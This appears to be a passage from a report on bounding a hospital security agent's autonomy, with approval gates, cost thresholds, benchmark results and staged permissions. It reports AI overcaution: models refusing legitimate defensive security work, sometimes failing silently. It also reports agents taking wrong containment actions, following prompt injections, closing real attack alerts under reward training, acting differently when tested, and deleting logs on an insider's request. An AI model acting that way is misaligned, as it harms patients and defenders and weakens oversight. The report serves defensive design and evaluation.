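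A plan for the 22 machines might let the agent isolate any that try to reach the blocked address at least ten more times before 07:00, up to six machines in total and two per department. The gate counts the attempts and enforces the limits. The analyst makes one decision, but has to judge in advance whether ten attempts are enough evidence to justify isolation.

People may examine plans more carefully than single steps. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably rejected some plans because they wanted the work done differently, not because they thought it was dangerous.

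Yan's results are less encouraging about decisions made in advance. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions. Some reviewed each action, while others first set rules to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action. Rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9 but did not reliably reduce total time. People who set rules also blocked a smaller share of the seven actions that went beyond the task, by 20 percentage points.

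Few of the unwanted actions ran automatically under the participants' rules. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for people who were asked about every action. The experiment does not establish why, but participants may have assumed that their rules had already removed the worst cases. A hospital plan should therefore permit or forbid specific actions, since a plan that relies mostly on "ask" leaves the hard decisions to night-shift staff.

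Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking the work of anyone with a long run of approvals. The hospital adopts both, and a second analyst rechecks a few approvals from each shift.

### When nobody answers

At 03:00, the deadline for the 22 workstations passes without a reply. The analyst on duty is dealing with another incident, and the on-call engineer has not picked up the phone.

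The approval gate could block the action until someone responds. This preserves the meaning of approval, because an agent that may act when nobody answers does not need permission. It also gives an attacker no reason to flood the queue or strike when staff are busy. In unattended sessions, Anthropic's auto mode stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. Stopping a coding task usually just causes a delay, but an intruder in a hospital can use that delay to reach more machines.

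The alternative is a temporary restriction weaker than the requested action. Bugal argues that some protective steps, such as preventing a user from opening more sessions, can begin before an investigation ends. He accepts that this may disrupt legitimate work, but some organisations would rather take a reversible precaution than let a possible attack continue.

The hospital has to authorise each restriction in advance. Otherwise, an unanswered request would give the agent a power that nobody had granted. The hospital also caps the number of restrictions, since an attacker could provoke them on purpose.

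| Unanswered request | What the gate does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate workstations on a log match alone | For four hours, stops them from connecting to other workstations but leaves clinical systems reachable | Slows an intruder while staff can still treat patients |
| Disable an office worker's account | For four hours, refuses new logins from outside the hospital | Hinders a remote intruder, and the employee can still work on site |
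| Disable a clinician's account | Waits and keeps calling | An on-call doctor may need records from home |
| Quarantine a file or kill a process | Waits | Staff may depend on the program |
| Share a report outside | Waits | Nobody can recall it |

Both restrictions lapse after four hours unless a person extends them. A lapse leaves the hospital no worse off than if the restriction had waited for approval. Isolated workstations stay disconnected until an analyst has checked them, because the evidence against them is stronger.

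The gate restricts the 22 workstations at 03:00 and keeps calling the analyst. When the analyst replies at 03:25, the firewall log shows two of them trying to reach the blocked address every minute, although nobody is logged in to either. The analyst isolates those two and lifts the restriction on the other 20.

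## Measuring restraint against usefulness

If the agent had isolated all 22 workstations several hours earlier, it would have stopped the intruder sooner but cut off 20 people unnecessarily. The hospital weighs such gains and losses when it sets the threshold for the agent to act alone, but it also needs a way to measure how often the agent gets the balance wrong.

### When acting beats waiting

The threshold compares the cost of a wrong action, *C*, with the loss from waiting for a person, now written *L* instead of *D*. Acting at once has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C* and waiting has one of *p* × *L*, so acting is better when

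*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

The hospital guessed its first cost figures. It has since asked its departments what an outage costs them and timed its staff's responses, and it now uses *L* = 15 units. The table uses the two earlier estimates, 17% for a log match alone and 91% for a match with independent endpoint evidence, on the assumption that the evidence against a server could be equally strong.

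| Action | *C* | Threshold | At 17% | At 91% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a workstation | 2 | 12% | Act | Act |
| Isolate a server | 200 | 93% | Wait | Wait |
| Restrict a server | 20 | 57% | Wait | Act |

The restriction stops the server from contacting the internet and other servers but leaves it available to the wards. At 91%, the expected loss is about 18 units for isolating the server, 14 for waiting, and 2 for restricting it. A milder action can therefore help the hospital more than better evidence would. This assumes that the restriction stops the attacker as well as isolation does. If it prevented only 10 of the 15 units of loss, the threshold for restricting the server would rise to 67%.

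Small changes in the inputs can reverse a decision. If one workstation in the hospital were infected instead of five, the two estimates would fall to 4% and 67%, and a log match would no longer justify isolating anything. The costs matter just as much. Each of the 22 workstations had about a 9% chance of infection, which is above the 5% threshold from the hospital's first cost guesses but below the new threshold of 12%.

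### Where the formula fails

The formula treats each machine separately. Suppose the agent isolates all 24 workstations that contacted the criminals' address. It prevents 4 × 15 = 60 units of harm on the infected machines and causes 20 × 2 = 40 on the clean ones, so the action seems worthwhile. But if eight of the clean machines are the only computers in the emergency department, losing them together might cause 60 units of harm instead of 16. The total harm caused is then 84 units, and isolating all 24 is a mistake even though each isolation passed the formula's test. Isolating only three of the four infected machines may also prevent less than 45 units of harm, because an intruder can often continue the attack from the fourth.

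An attacker who can raise *p* causes a different problem. The endpoint evidence had a likelihood ratio of 50 because a word processor had started the program on only 1% of the clean machines. Suppose the attacker emails staff a harmless document with a link to the listed address. When someone clicks the link, the word processor starts a browser that contacts the address. If a quarter of the clean machines on the list show this sign, the ratio falls from 50 to 2. The true probability for such a machine is then about 29%, but an agent that still uses the old ratio will calculate 91%.

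Accidental false alarms affect machines roughly at random, but an attacker can choose the machine with the highest *C* and needs only enough false evidence to cross the threshold. The gate must therefore require records that outsiders cannot write, however high the estimate is.

The formula also leaves out the option of investigating further before acting. If the 15 units of loss build up evenly over half an hour, one more minute of searching adds half a unit of loss on an infected machine, or less than 0.1 units on average when the chance of infection is 17%. Isolating the workstation immediately has an expected loss of about 1.7 units. Unless the attacker is moving very fast, the agent should run another query first.

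### OpenSec

Tests of current agents suggest that they often skip that query. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models in a simulated incident. A second language model plays the attacker and follows a fixed course: it sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to other machines, reaches the data and tries to send it out. The defending agent has 15 steps in which to search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate machines, block domains, reset accounts and file a report. Some of the evidence contains prompt injections. Barnes scores the actions the agent takes and ignores what its report claims about them.

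Each model played 40 episodes. The fourth column below follows from the two before it.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrong action | Share of containment episodes with a wrong action | Actions after trusted evidence | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
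| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

All four models found the real threat when they acted, but they often also acted against something harmless. Barnes concludes that they can detect attacks but lack restraint.

The third column in Barnes, the false-positive rate, is easy to misread because it counts episodes with at least one wrong action, not individual wrong actions. An agent that takes four correct actions and one wrong one in every episode has a false-positive rate of 100%, although only 20% of its actions are wrong. Barnes also reports between 0.42 and 0.44 wrong containment actions for each correct one, which suggests that roughly three in ten containment actions were wrong, still far too many for an agent that can disconnect servers.

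Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks the most restrained, but much of the difference comes from 15 episodes in which it contained nothing, even though every episode included an attack. When it acted, it made a mistake about as often as DeepSeek 3.2. It waited longest before its first containment but had fetched trusted evidence about the target before only 39% of its actions, so delay alone is a poor sign of care. The hospital's gate would help here because it blocks an agent from isolating a workstation without an EDR record from that machine.

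OpenSec's overall score gives a misleading ranking. A correct containment earns one point, a wrong one loses half a point, and a missed attack loses nothing. In the formula's terms, *C* is 0.5 and *L* is 1, so acting raises the expected score whenever *p* exceeds a third, whether the target is a reception computer or the medication server. Barnes also caps the penalties, so wrong actions beyond the cap lose no more points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the lowest score of the four. Barnes acknowledges that the score alone is not enough to judge whether an agent is ready for use.

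The injection results agree with those of Pasquini and colleagues. Obvious orders succeeded in at most 7% of episodes, while text that fitted the incident succeeded in 15–25%.

Forty episodes per model is a small sample, so the true share of GPT-5.2 episodes with a wrong action could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 91%. OpenSec is also inconsistent about the number of test scenarios, listing 20 at the standard level of difficulty but reporting that the evaluation used 40. If each model played the same 20 scenarios twice, the results are even less certain. All four models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. OpenSec's test design remains useful, but its percentages may not describe a current agent.

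### Alerts that agents wrongly dismiss

A newer experiment measures the opposite mistake, which is missing attacks. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM and tested five common agent designs built on the same model. The agents received 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack, and could search the SIEM before dismissing or escalating each one. The best design missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%.

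The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. When their searches returned nothing, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong machine or the wrong hour. When one design had its agent review its own decisions, the agent corrected 16 mistakes but introduced 79 new ones. The agents searched no harder before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, although a dismissed alert may never be reviewed again.

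The researchers then built AIDA, which divides the work among several agents. One agent plans the searches and proposes a decision, another runs the searches, and a third challenges the decision without seeing the first agent's reasoning. A fourth agent judges between them and can request more searches. It requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Since 18% of all alerts were real attacks, only about a dozen of the alerts it escalated were harmless.

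The test was easier than it appears from those figures. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A script that escalated every alert from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. The agents were not told this, so the comparison between designs is still informative, but it is weak evidence of how well they can separate an attack from harmless activity that sets off the same rule. Nearly all the attack alerts were also for website scans, which some security teams would deliberately dismiss.

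### Canale's simulated company

Counting alerts can also hide how many attacks an agent misses, because one attack may raise several alerts. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, counted both alerts and attacks in a simulated company, modelled on public descriptions of Google's systems, with 200 employees, 35 kinds of log and 26 types of attack. In the simulation, conventional detection software combines weak signals into alerts, and a language model decides which alerts an analyst needs to see.

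In a two-day test with 73 attacks, the detection software raised at least one alert for 39. The models closed about 90% of the false alarms, cutting them from 32.7 a day to about 3. They also closed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks (31–44%). Analysts would not have known about those attacks, and a SOC that measured only the length of its alert queue would have judged the models successful.

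Canale's remedy is to filter the alerts before the model sees them. Rare and severe signals go directly to analysts, as does any alert that the detection software gives a risk score of 0.9 or more. The model receives the rest and may close an alert only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9. Canale tested this arrangement with the model Gemini 4 and better detection software.

| Test | Attacks that reached analysts | False alarms a day | Attacks the model erased |
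|---|---|---|---|
| Three original simulated worlds | 127 of 209 (61%) | 5.8 | 0 of the 25 it could have erased |
| Attack types in those worlds that Canale had used to tune the rules | 113 of 128 (88%) | Not reported separately | 0 |
| Attack types in those worlds held out from tuning | 14 of 81 (17%) | Not reported separately | 0 |
| Three fresh worlds | 57% | 5.8 | 4 |

In the original worlds, 102 of the 127 detected attacks would have reached analysts whatever the model decided. The model erased none of the other 25, which is encouraging but still compatible with a true erasure rate of more than 10%, and it erased four attacks in the fresh worlds under this policy. The 17% result reflects missed detections. Since the model erased nothing in the original worlds, the detection software must have missed the other 67 attacks of unfamiliar types. Changing the rules about what the model may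 close would not recover these attacks, because they never raised an alert.

Checking the risk score before the model answers, rather than afterwards, changed no decisions but reduced model calls by 19%. The limits on closing kept four more attacks but added 2.5 false alarms a day. Better detection software had a much larger effect. In one world, replacing the simpler version with the better one raised the share of attacks Gemini 4 kept from 37% to 67%.

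A model's stated confidence is a weak safeguard. Two smaller models that Canale had trained gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer because their training examples did. The confidence rule therefore stopped nothing, and one of the models erased 15 of the 25 attacks left to it.

Some models performed worse after training by reward. A model earned one point for closing a false alarm and lost one for closing an attack. Sending an attack to review earned half a point, and sending a false alarm to review earned nothing. For an alert with probability *p* of being an attack, closing earns 1 − 2*p* on average and review earns 0.5*p*, so closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4. No hospital would choose to close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. The model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack before this training, and between 43% and 86% after it in six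 runs. Canale identifies the reward as a plausible but unproven cause, and a larger penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results.

Canale also let the model contain attacks automatically when it judged an alert malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8.

| | A person reviews every alert | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, out of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
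| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |
| Automatic actions a day | None | 16, of which 2 were wrong |

Two of the 16 actions were wrong, so about 87% were right. By the hospital's thresholds, that is more than enough for workstations but not enough for isolating servers. The bigger loss is the 15 attacks that only the human reviewers contained. In this test, the model could both contain attacks and close alerts. An agent that acts on the clearest cases and leaves every other alert open might keep much of the speed without losing those attacks. The hospital's rules come close to this, but Canale did not test it.

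Canale's simulated company is easier to defend than a real one in some ways. Every system keeps a log, and the records that link a person to a device are complete by default. The simulated worlds also contain 35 to 49 attacks a day for 200 people, so false alarms take up a smaller share of the analysts' work than they would in a hospital. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which came from a single kind of log, Canale's software detected the staged intrusion only once within a realistic number of alerts. The study is better evidence of how such a system can fail than of how many attacks it would catch.

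### Planners that abstain

If a model's stated confidence is unreliable, an agent could look for disagreement among its own proposals. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, have a model propose several next actions and predict how much recovery time would remain after each one. The planner then calculates a consistency score,

λ = exp(−β × *V*),

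where *V* is the variance of the predicted times and β sets how quickly the score falls as they spread out. If λ is no higher than a threshold γ, the planner abstains. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the shortest predicted time.

With β = 0.01, predictions of 10, 11 and 12 hours give a score of 0.99, while 5, 20 and 35 hours give 0.22. A planner with γ = 0.8 would act in the first case and abstain in the second. After abstaining, it tests the leading action in a digital twin (a working copy of the network) or asks an expert. It then adds the result to the model's input and generates new proposals.

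Hammar and colleagues set γ from past cases in which the planner's preferred action was a bad one. Suppose the hospital has 19 of these bad proposals on record and wants no more than a 10% chance that the planner carries out another. It sets γ to the eighteenth-lowest of their scores. A new bad proposal's score, if it comes from the same source, is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions around the old ones. Only the top two positions are above γ, so the chance that the planner carries it out is at most 2 in 20. For a limit of 1%, the hospital would need at least 99 bad proposals on record, because with fewer the planner would always abstain.

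The guarantee limits how often a bad proposal gets through. It does not limit the share of actions taken that are bad, which also depends on how often the model proposes good ones. The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the old ones. An attacker who writes a convincing report breaks that condition, and might lead the model to make the same wrong proposal every time, which would give a high consistency score.

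Here, a "bad" action means a hallucinated one, which is any action that does not shorten the expected recovery time. By this definition, closing a hospital ward's network would not count as bad if it sped up recovery, even if it harmed patients. The researchers note that an organisation can add its own constraints, such as keeping a service available.

On four public sets of incidents, the planner shortened recovery by up to 30% compared with leading models such as OpenAI's o3. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) reported up to 22% for an earlier planner and named abstention as a possible improvement. Both results come from recorded incidents. In a live attack, time spent consulting a digital twin or an expert adds to *L*, so abstention suits a server with a high *C* better than a workstation.

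### Models that refuse defensive work

An agent can also hold back regardless of the evidence, because developers train models to refuse help with hacking and a defender's questions can look like an attacker's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a competition in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them.

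| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| Hardening a system against attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

The models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed the statement from the requests that had it, refusals fell to 13.7%. One explanation is that attackers often make the same claim. A hospital that tells its agent "you are authorised to analyse threats" may therefore make refusals more likely. The refusal figures include vague answers as well as outright refusals, which raises them somewhat.

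Safeguards on commercial models were still blocking defensive security work in 2026. After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company instead used GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and finished in hours what would usually take days. SC Media reports that the attack record covered more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) notes that the company did not name the model that refused, so outsiders cannot tell whether another commercial model would have helped. In *The safety penalty*, published on the blog of Cisco's threat research group, Bianco (2026) argues that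 such restrictions slow defenders down during an incident while attackers face none.

Removing the safeguards would also be dangerous, because attackers have persuaded models to help them by posing as defenders. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* quotes an analyst, Shrenik Kothari, who wants AI companies to control who gets which abilities instead of applying one refusal rule to everyone. OpenAI has a trusted access programme of this kind, but admitted Hugging Face to it only after the attack.

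A refusal is more dangerous in an agent than in a chatbot. A chatbot user can rephrase the question, but Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail silently and still report that it has finished. The hospital's software therefore records each refusal as a failed step and sends the case to an analyst. Hugging Face advises defenders to test and prepare a model they can run on their own machines before an incident. Running the model locally also keeps stolen passwords and other evidence in-house. The hospital prepares such a model and sends the model's proposals through the same policy gate.

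### What the hospital measures

The hospital reports five measures together because an agent could avoid isolating the wrong machine by refusing every task, or avoid missing an attack by isolating everything.

| Measure | How the hospital counts it | How an agent could look good without being useful |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions per action | Containment actions against harmless targets, divided by all containment actions, for each kind of action and target | By acting only in obvious cases |
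| Missed attacks | Attacks with no containment and no open alert, divided by all known attacks | By isolating or escalating everything |
| Time to containment | Minutes from the first alert, with uncontained attacks listed beside the median | By containing only the easy attacks |
| Disruption | Hours of lost service, weighted by what the machine does | By never acting |
| Approvals used | Requests and minutes of staff time for each attack contained | By sending too few doubtful cases to people |

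The note about uncontained attacks matters because of results like Canale's, where a median of 8.9 minutes looks much better than 28.7 minutes but leaves out every attack that the system failed to contain.

Missed attacks are the hardest to count because people may never discover them. The hospital stages harmless imitations of attacks, including types that its engineers did not use when they wrote the rules. It also adds any attacks that analysts find in their daily sample of alerts. It counts attacks as well as alerts and treats a refusal that stops an investigation as a miss unless a person takes over the case.

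To calculate the other measures, the hospital needs an exact record of what the agent did. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) requires an agent to list its containment actions at each stage, with the time and every machine, address, account or service directly affected. The hospital takes this list from the gate because the agent's version may be wrong. The hospital also adds indirect effects, such as a ward losing its printer because the agent isolated the computer that controlled it.

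A test also needs a comparison with an agent that does nothing. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) reports that only such a comparison revealed one fault in its test. Some of the defenders' actions switched machines off, and doing nothing was a very good strategy when the attacker was inactive. Another fault left the defenders with no record of attempts to reach other parts of the network, so even a good agent could not have detected that step.

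The hospital replays 300 cases, each about one workstation. Thirty of them are real or staged attacks. It tests its own agent on a cautious and an eager setting, and compares both with an agent that never acts. The results are invented, and the last two columns use the hospital's values for *C* and *L*.

| Setting | Isolations | Wrong isolations | Attacks left for a person | Loss, workstations | Loss if all were servers |
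|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0 | 0 | 30 | 450 | 450 |
| Cautious | 20 | 2 (10%) | 12 | 184 | 580 |
| Eager | 60 | 32 (53%) | 2 | 94 | 6,430 |

For workstations, the eager setting has the lowest loss, although more than half of its isolations are wrong. It isolates 40 more machines than the cautious setting, and 10 of those (25%) are infected, well above the 12% threshold. For servers, the agent that never acts does best, and even a 10% error rate is too high.

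The workstation result assumes that the 32 mistakes are spread over many weeks and departments. If they all happened on one night, the cost could be far higher than 64 units. The hospital therefore runs the cautious setting and sends the other 40 proposals to analysts. At four minutes each, reviewing them takes two hours and 40 minutes over the whole set of cases. If the analysts answer quickly, the ten infected machines among those proposals cost the hospital less than the full 15 units each.

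## Granting, widening and withdrawing permissions over time

The hospital's replay of 300 cases helped it choose a setting, but the replay is weak evidence for giving the agent more freedom. On the cautious setting, the agent isolated only 20 workstations, two of them wrongly. With so few isolations, the true share of wrong ones could be as high as 28%. The replay also couldn't show how staff or an attacker would respond to a real isolation. The hospital therefore widens the agent's permissions in stages and prepares in case it has to withdraw them.

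### Four stages

| Stage | What the agent does | What the hospital records | What can mislead the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Works through past incidents | Model version, instructions, tools, evidence available at the time, the proposal, and what staff eventually found | Old records may give away the answer |
| Proposals without effect | Proposes actions on live alerts, which the gate checks but does not run | The same, plus the gate's decision and what analysts did on their own | Nobody learns what the action would have disrupted |
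| Approved actions | Acts after an analyst agrees | The same, plus who approved, how long they took, and any change or reversal | Analysts may approve mistakes |
| Bounded independent action | Acts alone within set limits | The same, plus how much of each limit it has used and a later check of the outcome | Staff may not notice a mistake |

During a replay, the software must hide everything staff wrote after the moment of decision, such as a ticket's final verdict. In the second stage, analysts should not see the agent's proposals, because a wrong verdict can change their judgement. An approval in the third stage doesn't prove the action was right, so someone other than the approver checks the outcome a week later.

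Live alerts also give better evidence than replays because a model may behave differently when it is being tested, a risk the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn about. Old dates or artificial machine names could show the model that it is in a replay.

Deutsche Telekom and Vodafone used similar steps in a proof of concept in which AI turns contract terms into rules for network access. According to Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*, their safeguards include a dry run, human approval of high-risk identity changes and a controlled rollout. They also feed the system conflicting or incomplete data to expose weaknesses. The hospital can run the same test in the second stage, when a bad proposal has no effect.

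### How many cases a promotion needs

Suppose the agent takes *n* independent actions and none is wrong. If its true rate of wrong actions is *e*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *e* that makes this chance 5%:

*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If an agent takes no wrong actions in 300 cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases with no wrong actions, or more if the agent makes any mistakes.

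| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no mistakes | With one mistake | With two mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | About 300 | About 470 | About 630 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 | About 6,300 |

Only cases where the agent acts, or proposes to act, count towards these totals. At four actions a week, 59 cases take 15 weeks, 300 take almost a year and a half, and 3,000 take more than 14 years. A track record therefore cannot establish a very low error rate for a rare action such as isolating a server.

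The hospital's cost formula gives a starting point for choosing the rate. Acting alone is better on average while the share of wrong actions stays below

*L* / (*C* + *L*),

which is 88% for isolating a workstation. Even a 28% error rate would pass. A 1% limit suits an action whose mistakes cost 99 times as much as waiting. The hospital sets stricter limits than the formula does because several mistakes may happen at once.

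It also sets the number of cases and permitted mistakes in advance. If it checked the results after every case and promoted the agent as soon as they looked good, an unreliable agent would have many chances to pass.

### Why a clean record can mislead

A quarter in which the agent rarely acts provides little evidence of its reliability. If it acts six times without a mistake, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is still 39%.

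Mistakes can also take a long time to surface. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that one of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days. If mistakes at the hospital took that long to discover, a 90-day record would contain only 18 days of reliable results. The hospital therefore counts a case only after somebody has checked its outcome.

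Related cases provide less evidence than the same number of separate ones. Suppose 300 isolations came from ten incidents, with *m* = 30 in each. If ρ is the correlation between mistakes in the same incident, the effective number of cases is roughly

300 / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ).

With ρ = 0.5, the 300 isolations are equivalent to about 19 independent cases, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 14%. With ρ = 1, they are equivalent to ten, and the bound is 26%. The hospital can't estimate ρ because its record contains no mistakes, so it counts each incident as one case.

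The calculation assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, so it fails against an attacker who adapts. Someone who controls a feed could publish accurate indicators for a year, then add the blood-test laboratory's address. The hospital therefore keeps its protected list and its caps on total actions, no matter how good the agent's record becomes.

### How organisations widen permissions in practice

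Many organisations seem to widen permissions faster than they build controls. Illumio, which sells software for limiting access between systems, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in October 2026. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports that 70% let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. While 84% claimed to see how AI systems access data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes, and 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

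Illumio benefits if customers worry about excessive access, and the respondents reported on their own organisations. The 70% figure does not measure how many decisions they had handed over or how risky those decisions were. Security operations may be more cautious. In an undated survey by Darktrace, which sells AI security software, 14% of security professionals let AI take some remediation actions independently in their SOC, while 70% required human approval.

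Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at the vendor Illumio, told Help Net Security that organisations put off restricting a new agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." A survey by Cequence, which sells protection for AI agents, and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates found that 94% of enterprises trust that their agents do not have excessive permissions, but only 33% enforce this. SecurityBrief UK reports that the survey also found that 31% of agent pilots had been paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned, possibly with their access still active.

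An expiry date makes somebody reconsider each permission. At the hospital, an agent's permission to act independently lasts 90 days, after which the agent needs human approval again unless the permission's owner renews it. Before renewing it, the owner must review the agent's recent actions and remove permissions the agent no longer uses. Staff test emergency-only permissions in a drill before renewing them. When the hospital retires an agent, it deletes the agent's account and credentials.

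### Triggers for withdrawal

Some events should reduce the agent's autonomy before the expiry date. The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent when it behaves unexpectedly. The hospital puts these rules in the gate so they work even when nobody is at a desk.

| Trigger | What the gate does at once | What the hospital needs before restoring the permission |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong action | Requires approval for that kind of action | The cause, and a replay in which the corrected rule prevents the mistake |
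| A new model version | Requires approval for every containment action | Replays on both versions, then a period of live proposals |
| A changed tool | Refuses calls to that tool | An engineer's test of what the tool now does |
| A compromised feed | Stops accepting the feed as evidence and lists the actions that relied on it | The supplier's explanation and a fresh check of the feed |

One mistake justifies pausing the agent, but not necessarily returning it to an earlier stage. If the agent takes 50 independent actions a quarter, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, it has a 64% chance of making at least one mistake that quarter. A rule that demoted agents after one mistake would therefore usually demote a reliable one. The chance of three or more mistakes is about 8% for this agent, but 89% for one with a 10% error rate. The hospital therefore demotes the agent after three mistakes in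 a quarter, two with the same cause, or one that harms a patient.

A new model version makes the old track record much less relevant. The gate checks the version named in each reply and pauses the agent's independent action if the hospital has not approved that version. Running a few test cases each day may reveal changes that the version name does not show. If possible, the old model keeps working while the new one makes proposals that are not carried out.

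For tools, the gate compares the current description and list of arguments with the approved copy. Descriptions matter because the agencies warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. The comparison cannot detect a change in a tool's behavior if its description stays the same.

### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

Analysts can stop the agent by cancelling its session token at the gate, but this may fail if the gate has a fault. The hospital therefore has a backup script that works without the agent or the gate. It disables the gate's credentials directly in the firewall, the EDR system and the staff directory, and runs from an emergency account that the agent cannot disable.

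The script also cancels commands that other systems have accepted but not yet carried out. An EDR system may hold an isolation command for a laptop that is switched off, then run it when the laptop reconnects. Existing blocks and isolations stay in place, because lifting them all could release an intruder. Any analyst on duty may stop the agent, but only the head of the SOC may restart it. An attacker might want the agent stopped, so every stop alerts the on-call engineer and sends open cases to analysts.

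Undo procedures need testing too. Each month, staff isolate a spare workstation, disable a test account and quarantine a harmless file, then time how long it takes to reverse each action. They repeat the exercise with the login server unavailable, since an outage could lock them out of the console they use to undo the actions.

In October 2026, NIST (the US National Institute of Standards and Technology), the National Security Agency and CISA published ten practices for incidents involving AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies recommend replaying an incident to check that stronger controls would have caught it. They also recommend confirming, before restarting an agent, that monitoring, logging, shutdown and permission limits work.

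### Logs the agent cannot alter

The joint guidance describes an agent that has permission to install software updates and write to almost any file. When an insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", it does both. The agencies advise keeping agents in areas where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

At the hospital, the gate records every proposal, including those it refuses, and sends a copy to separate storage that nobody can edit. Each record contains a hash of the one before it:

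*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ),

where *rᵢ* is the new record and *H* is the hash function. Changing an old record changes every hash after it. An intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the hospital also saves the latest hash on another system every hour.

The firewall, EDR system and staff directory keep their own logs of what the agent did. The TechRadar article recommends relying on records from the affected systems and treating the agent's own account as an unverified claim. The hospital compares those records with the gate's log each day. A firewall change with no matching entry in the gate's log would mean something had bypassed the gate.

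### Who answers for a mistake

Nandakumara argues that the organisation that deploys an agent is responsible for what it does. Within the organisation, he wants the business leader who approved the agent's use to be responsible for the outcome, and the chief information security officer to be responsible for the agent's limits and the means to stop it. This division makes sense for a hospital because the security team can measure the agent's error rate but cannot decide how much disruption a ward should accept.

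But a contract can make a vendor pay for some losses, even if the hospital remains answerable to its patients, so his claim that the vendor is "never the answer" goes too far. National Law Review advises organisations to check the notice, cooperation and indemnity terms in their contracts with model developers.

| Party | Responsibility at the hospital |
|---|---|
| Head of the SOC | Collects the evidence, maintains the gate and can stop the agent |
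| Director of operations | Decides what disruption is acceptable and signs each promotion |
| Clinical manager | Must agree to any permission that affects patient care |
| Vendor | Gives notice of model and tool changes, reports faults and helps investigate incidents |

### What official guidance asks for

None of the main government documents on AI agents requires a hospital to follow these stages, though existing laws on privacy, patient safety and incident reporting still apply.

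| Document | Status | Advice on permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from five countries, May 2026 | Recommendations | Widen access and autonomy in phases, and reduce them after failures |
| Ten incident practices from three US agencies, October 2026 | Voluntary, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Use least privilege, and verify containment before a restart |
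| NIST's work on agent identity | In development | Give each agent its own identity, with minimal, temporary and revocable access |

The joint guidance recommends expanding agents' autonomy gradually and limiting agents to low-risk tasks. An organisation can follow both recommendations by expanding autonomy only within low-risk work. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) took a slightly more open position, advising organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope. It says autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance mature, but does not specify how much evidence is enough.

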